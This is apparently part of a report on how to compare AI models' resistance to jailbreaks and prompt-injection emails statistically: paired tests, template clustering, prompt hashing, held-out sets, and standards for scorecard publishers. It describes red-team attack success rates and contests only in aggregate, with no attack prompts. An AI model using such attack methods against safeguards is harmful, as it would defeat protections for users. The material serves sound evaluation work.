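The attack success rate (ASR) is 14.0 percent for A and 10.4 percent for B, a gap of 3.6 percentage points. Another 500 emails of the same kind would have given a somewhat different gap, so the insurer needs to know how much of this one could be luck. If each model had faced its own separate sample of 500 emails, the standard error of the gap would be

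√(0.14 × 0.86/500 + 0.104 × 0.896/500) = 0.0207, or 2.07 points.

The gap is 1.74 times as large, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.08. If the two models were equally vulnerable, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 8 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the *p*-value is below 0.05.

But both models faced the same emails, and this calculation ignores that. If success against one model had nothing to do with success against the other, only about 7 emails would have beaten both (0.14 × 0.104 × 500). In fact 30 did, because some emails are simply better attacks. A paired test removes this shared variation by looking only at the 62 emails that succeeded against one model and failed against the other. If A and B were equally vulnerable, each of those emails would be as likely to beat A as B, so the split should be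 near 31 to 31. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

*z* = (40 − 22) / √(40 + 22) = 2.29

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.02 (an exact calculation gives 0.03). The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 6.7 points, whereas treating the samples as separate gives −0.5 to 7.7. B is probably the more resistant model, but its lead could be anywhere from trivial to almost half of the attack success rate against A.

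Pairing also reduces the number of emails needed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the insurer would need about 750 shared emails if the models disagreed as often as they do here. With separate samples, it would need about 1,300 for each model. The international network recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, when choosing a test. RiskRubric ran just over 200 adversarial prompts per model at its launch, according to Sima. With 200 independent prompts, a measured rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so it can be distinguished from 30 percent but not from 12.

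The 62 emails are also the best place to look for judging errors. If the judge wrongly counted five of the 40 successes against A alone, the split would become 35 to 22 and the *p*-value would rise to about 0.09. People should read both models' responses to all 62 emails without knowing which model wrote which. They should also read a random sample of the other 438, where the judge may have missed successes, and measure the judge's error rates for each model separately.

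A ranking of many models needs more caution than a single comparison. Ten models form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally vulnerable, about two pairs would show a "significant" difference at the 0.05 level. A publisher can use a stricter cutoff or give the same rank to models whose scores don't differ significantly.

### When 500 prompts are worth 75

The calculations so far assume that the 500 emails are independent of each other. Suppose the insurer actually wrote 25 templates and made 20 versions of each by changing names and wording. If a model sees through one version of a fake message from the claims department, it will probably see through most of the other 19. The standard formula for the effective number of prompts is

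*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the number per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. A correlation of 0 means that versions of one template behave no more alike than any other prompts, and 1 means that they all succeed or all fail. With a correlation of 0.3, the result is

500 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 500 / 6.7 ≈ 75.

The insurer's 500 emails would provide about as much information as 75 independent ones, and the standard error would be √6.7, or about 2.6, times as large. For the comparison of A and B, the relevant correlation is between *differences* in the two models' results. If that is also 0.3, the *p*-value rises from 0.02 to about 0.37, and the apparent lead could easily be due to chance. Even a correlation of 0.05 would raise the *p*-value to about 0.10.

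Writing more versions of each template hardly helps. With 1,000 versions of each of its 25 templates, the insurer would have 25,000 emails, which would provide about as much information as 83 independent ones. If it instead kept its original total of 500 emails but used 100 templates with five versions of each, they would provide about as much information as 227 independent emails.

Large published totals can also represent far fewer independent tests. CalypsoAI's agents proposed 20 new attacks and wrote 10,000 prompts. If each attack accounted for 500 prompts and the correlation within each attack was 0.3, the set would be equivalent to about 66 independent prompts. In Gray Swan's November contest, 1,179 people made all 157,308 successful attempts, an average of 133 each. Attempts by one person are likely to resemble each other, so the total probably overstates how many independent attempts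 the contest collected.

How much clustering matters depends on which attacks the tester wants to generalize to. Timm and colleagues drew their 1,000 random attacks from all the valid combinations of techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit and published 95 percent intervals for the results. By their method, the interval for the true share of universal jailbreaks is about 1.1 to 2.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 18, and 0 to 0.4 percent for Claude Fable 5, which had none. These intervals are sound for attacks from that toolkit but too narrow for jailbreaks in general, because all the combinations reuse the same 67 techniques.

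A simple remedy is to calculate the gap between A and B for each template and treat the results as 25 observations. NIST's report AI 800-3 describes a more flexible remedy that uses a family of statistical models to estimate how much of the variation comes from differences in item difficulty. NIST tried these statistical models on 22 leading language models and three general benchmarks, and in many cases they gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. Evaluators could use the same approach for attacks, with templates as an extra source of variation.

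### Checking a test that has to stay private

The insurer can keep its emails private, but a publisher wants strangers to believe its results. Releasing all its attacks helps criminals and lets developers train their models on them. But if it releases none, readers can't tell whether the prompts were harmful or whether the publisher changed them after seeing the scores. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends "selective disclosure", in which testers document their methods, settings and uncertainty but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

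A publisher can release much of the evidence without releasing any attacks. A row in a results file might record that attack 117, from template 6, succeeded against A and failed against B. Such a row would be of little use to an attacker, but a file of them would let any reader run the paired test and check for clustering. Stanford AIMS's *JailbreakBench* publishes more than this for an older, public test. It has 2,001 items with the models' outputs under five jailbreak methods, and it keeps the verdicts of different judges separate, so others can judge the same responses again.

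The publisher can prove that it hasn't changed the prompts by posting a hash of each one before the test, along with hashes of the judge's instructions and the analysis plan. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. The publisher should add a long random string to each prompt before hashing it, since otherwise someone could guess a likely prompt and check the guess against the hash. When the publisher later reveals a prompt and its random string, anyone can confirm that the prompt belonged to the original set.

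The publisher should then release a sample that it didn't choose. An outsider or a public lottery can pick the prompts after the fingerprints are online. If 25 of 500 prompts were harmless, a random sample of 50 would include at least one about 93 percent of the time. The publisher then has to replace the released prompts before the next round.

Fingerprints don't show that the publisher ran the test as described. A publisher could also post fingerprints for ten test sets and reveal only the one with the most convenient result. A public register would expose this by showing how many sets the publisher had committed to.

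Another safeguard is to hold out a random part of the test set and not send it to any hosted model until the final comparison. If a model resists 95 percent of the attacks its developer has already received but only 70 percent of the held-out ones, the developer has probably learned from the old attacks. MLCommons similarly splits its AILuminate safety test in each language into 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test. A government agency can also keep the held-out data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new program that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that process images as well as text.

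An outside auditor working under a confidentiality agreement could make checks that the public can't, such as matching all the prompts to their fingerprints, repeating a random part of the test, rereading a sample of the judge's verdicts and searching the logs for runs that the publisher left out. The auditor should do this within days, because a developer may change a hosted model. The auditor should also be free to publish the findings without the publisher's approval.

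Finally, developers should have a right of reply. A developer that receives the failed cases before publication is well placed to notice whether a tester used the wrong version or left a filter off. FAR.AI privately sent the affected developers unredacted transcripts of its successful attacks. Replies need a deadline, and developers shouldn't be able to prevent publication. A developer might also use the notice period to block the particular attacks it received, so the publisher should report the original result with its date and list any retest separately.

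### Existing standards and who follows them

Antivirus companies had similar arguments about tests years ago. Jacob (2017), in *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*, reported that several controversies over published tests had shown a need for objective standards. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) responded with rules about procedure. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets expectations for both vendors and testers and requires a test plan. Its *Test Plan Template and Usage Directions* (2020) provides the structure for that plan.

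In a statement hosted by the testing company SE Labs, AMTSO says the standard makes tests fair for vendors and transparent for customers, and gives testers who follow it more credibility. No study appears to have measured whether the standard made antivirus tests more accurate. A tester could follow a test plan and still use a poor sample of malware. Even so, AI scorecards could easily copy the practice of writing a plan before there are results, which would make some of the selective reporting described earlier easier to detect.

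AILuminate is a standard test rather than a set of rules for testers. It grades a model by comparing its share of violating responses with that of a reference system. A "Good" grade covers rates from half to one and a half times the reference system's rate. If the reference rate is 2 percent, models with rates of 1.1 and 2.9 percent both get a "Good", though one fails more than twice as often as the other. If the reference rate were 1 percent, the model with the 2.9 percent rate would get only a "Fair".

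AILuminate's safety test is the widest known application of the standards described here. It has been run on more than 100 models and is included in Stanford's annual AI survey. Its jailbreak test is far less mature. The draft, version 0.5, is in English only, covers single-turn attacks and doesn't name the models tested. MLCommons warns that the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. It planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026 but still listed the draft in June. The draft has probably had little direct effect on purchases, because buyers can't use anonymous results to choose a model.

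At its public launch, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organizations, announced the release of AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum*). The standard covers access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). At a minimum, evaluators need to be able to send a model open-ended queries. They also need enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their results.

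Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes that evaluators can get access. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access behind them had at most partial independence. Security vendors are much richer than most of those teams, but they also depend on developers for access, as CalypsoAI found when Google's rate limit kept it from testing Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear how many evaluators follow AEF-1, and no study appears to have compared tests that meet it with tests that don't.

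Governments have produced guidance on automated tests in general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026. The international network based its own guidance on that draft, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) introduced it on July 24. The network says that evaluators should validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample and document every change they make while refining a test. The guidance explicitly excludes red-team testing, so a scorecard publisher can borrow most of the advice but can't claim that it covers the publisher's work. The guidance is also too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

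International standards bodies are working on red teaming, but slowly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, published in November 2025, applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. Part 7 will cover red teaming itself, including how to choose objectives and plan and carry out an assessment. Work on it began in April 2025, and it was still at an early stage in August 2026. A proposed Part 8 would add methods for analyzing and interpreting results, the area where many scorecards are weakest.

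So there is no finished, widely adopted standard for comparing models under attack. A publisher would have to combine AMTSO's test plan, AEF-1's conditions for independence and the network's advice on scoring with its own rules for attacks and budgets.

### Questions to ask about any scorecard

1. What attacks did the models face, and how many attempts did the attacker get?
2. Which version, settings and filters did the tester use for each model?
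3. How often does the judge make each kind of mistake on each model?
4. How large is the margin of error, and does it allow for similar prompts?
5. Does the score count refusals of harmless requests?
6. What can an outsider check?
7. What does the publisher sell, and to whom?

The table applies these questions to four scorecards. The Gray Swan column covers its tests of chemical and biological misuse, and the F5 column covers its security index, CASI. A dash marks a question to check in the publisher's full methodology.

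| Question | FAR.AI | Gray Swan | Artificial Analysis | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and attempts | 1,000 random and 500 expert combinations, all static | Single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks; chance of a break in one attempt | Five evaluations, one of them built around common adversarial techniques | Jailbreaks and prompt injections, updated monthly |
| Version, settings and filters | Reasoning effort differed between models | One report per model release | Closed models through developers' own services; open-weight models without filters | Some entries name a setting |
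| Judge's mistakes | Missed 23.6% of successes overall; no usable miss rate for Claude or GPT models | – | – | – |
| Margin of error | 95% intervals, valid for its own toolkit | – | – | – |
| Harmless requests | Not counted | Not counted | Counted, with less weight than harmful ones | Not counted |
| Outside checks | Published method; some attacks held back | Private items; public changelog and a way to report errors | Four of the five evaluations come from public tests | Public data files; no published weights |
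| Publisher's business | Nonprofit; has tested safeguards for OpenAI | Tests models for developers and sells protection | Sells benchmarking to AI companies; wrote its risk taxonomy with NVIDIA and Microsoft | Sells testing and protection |
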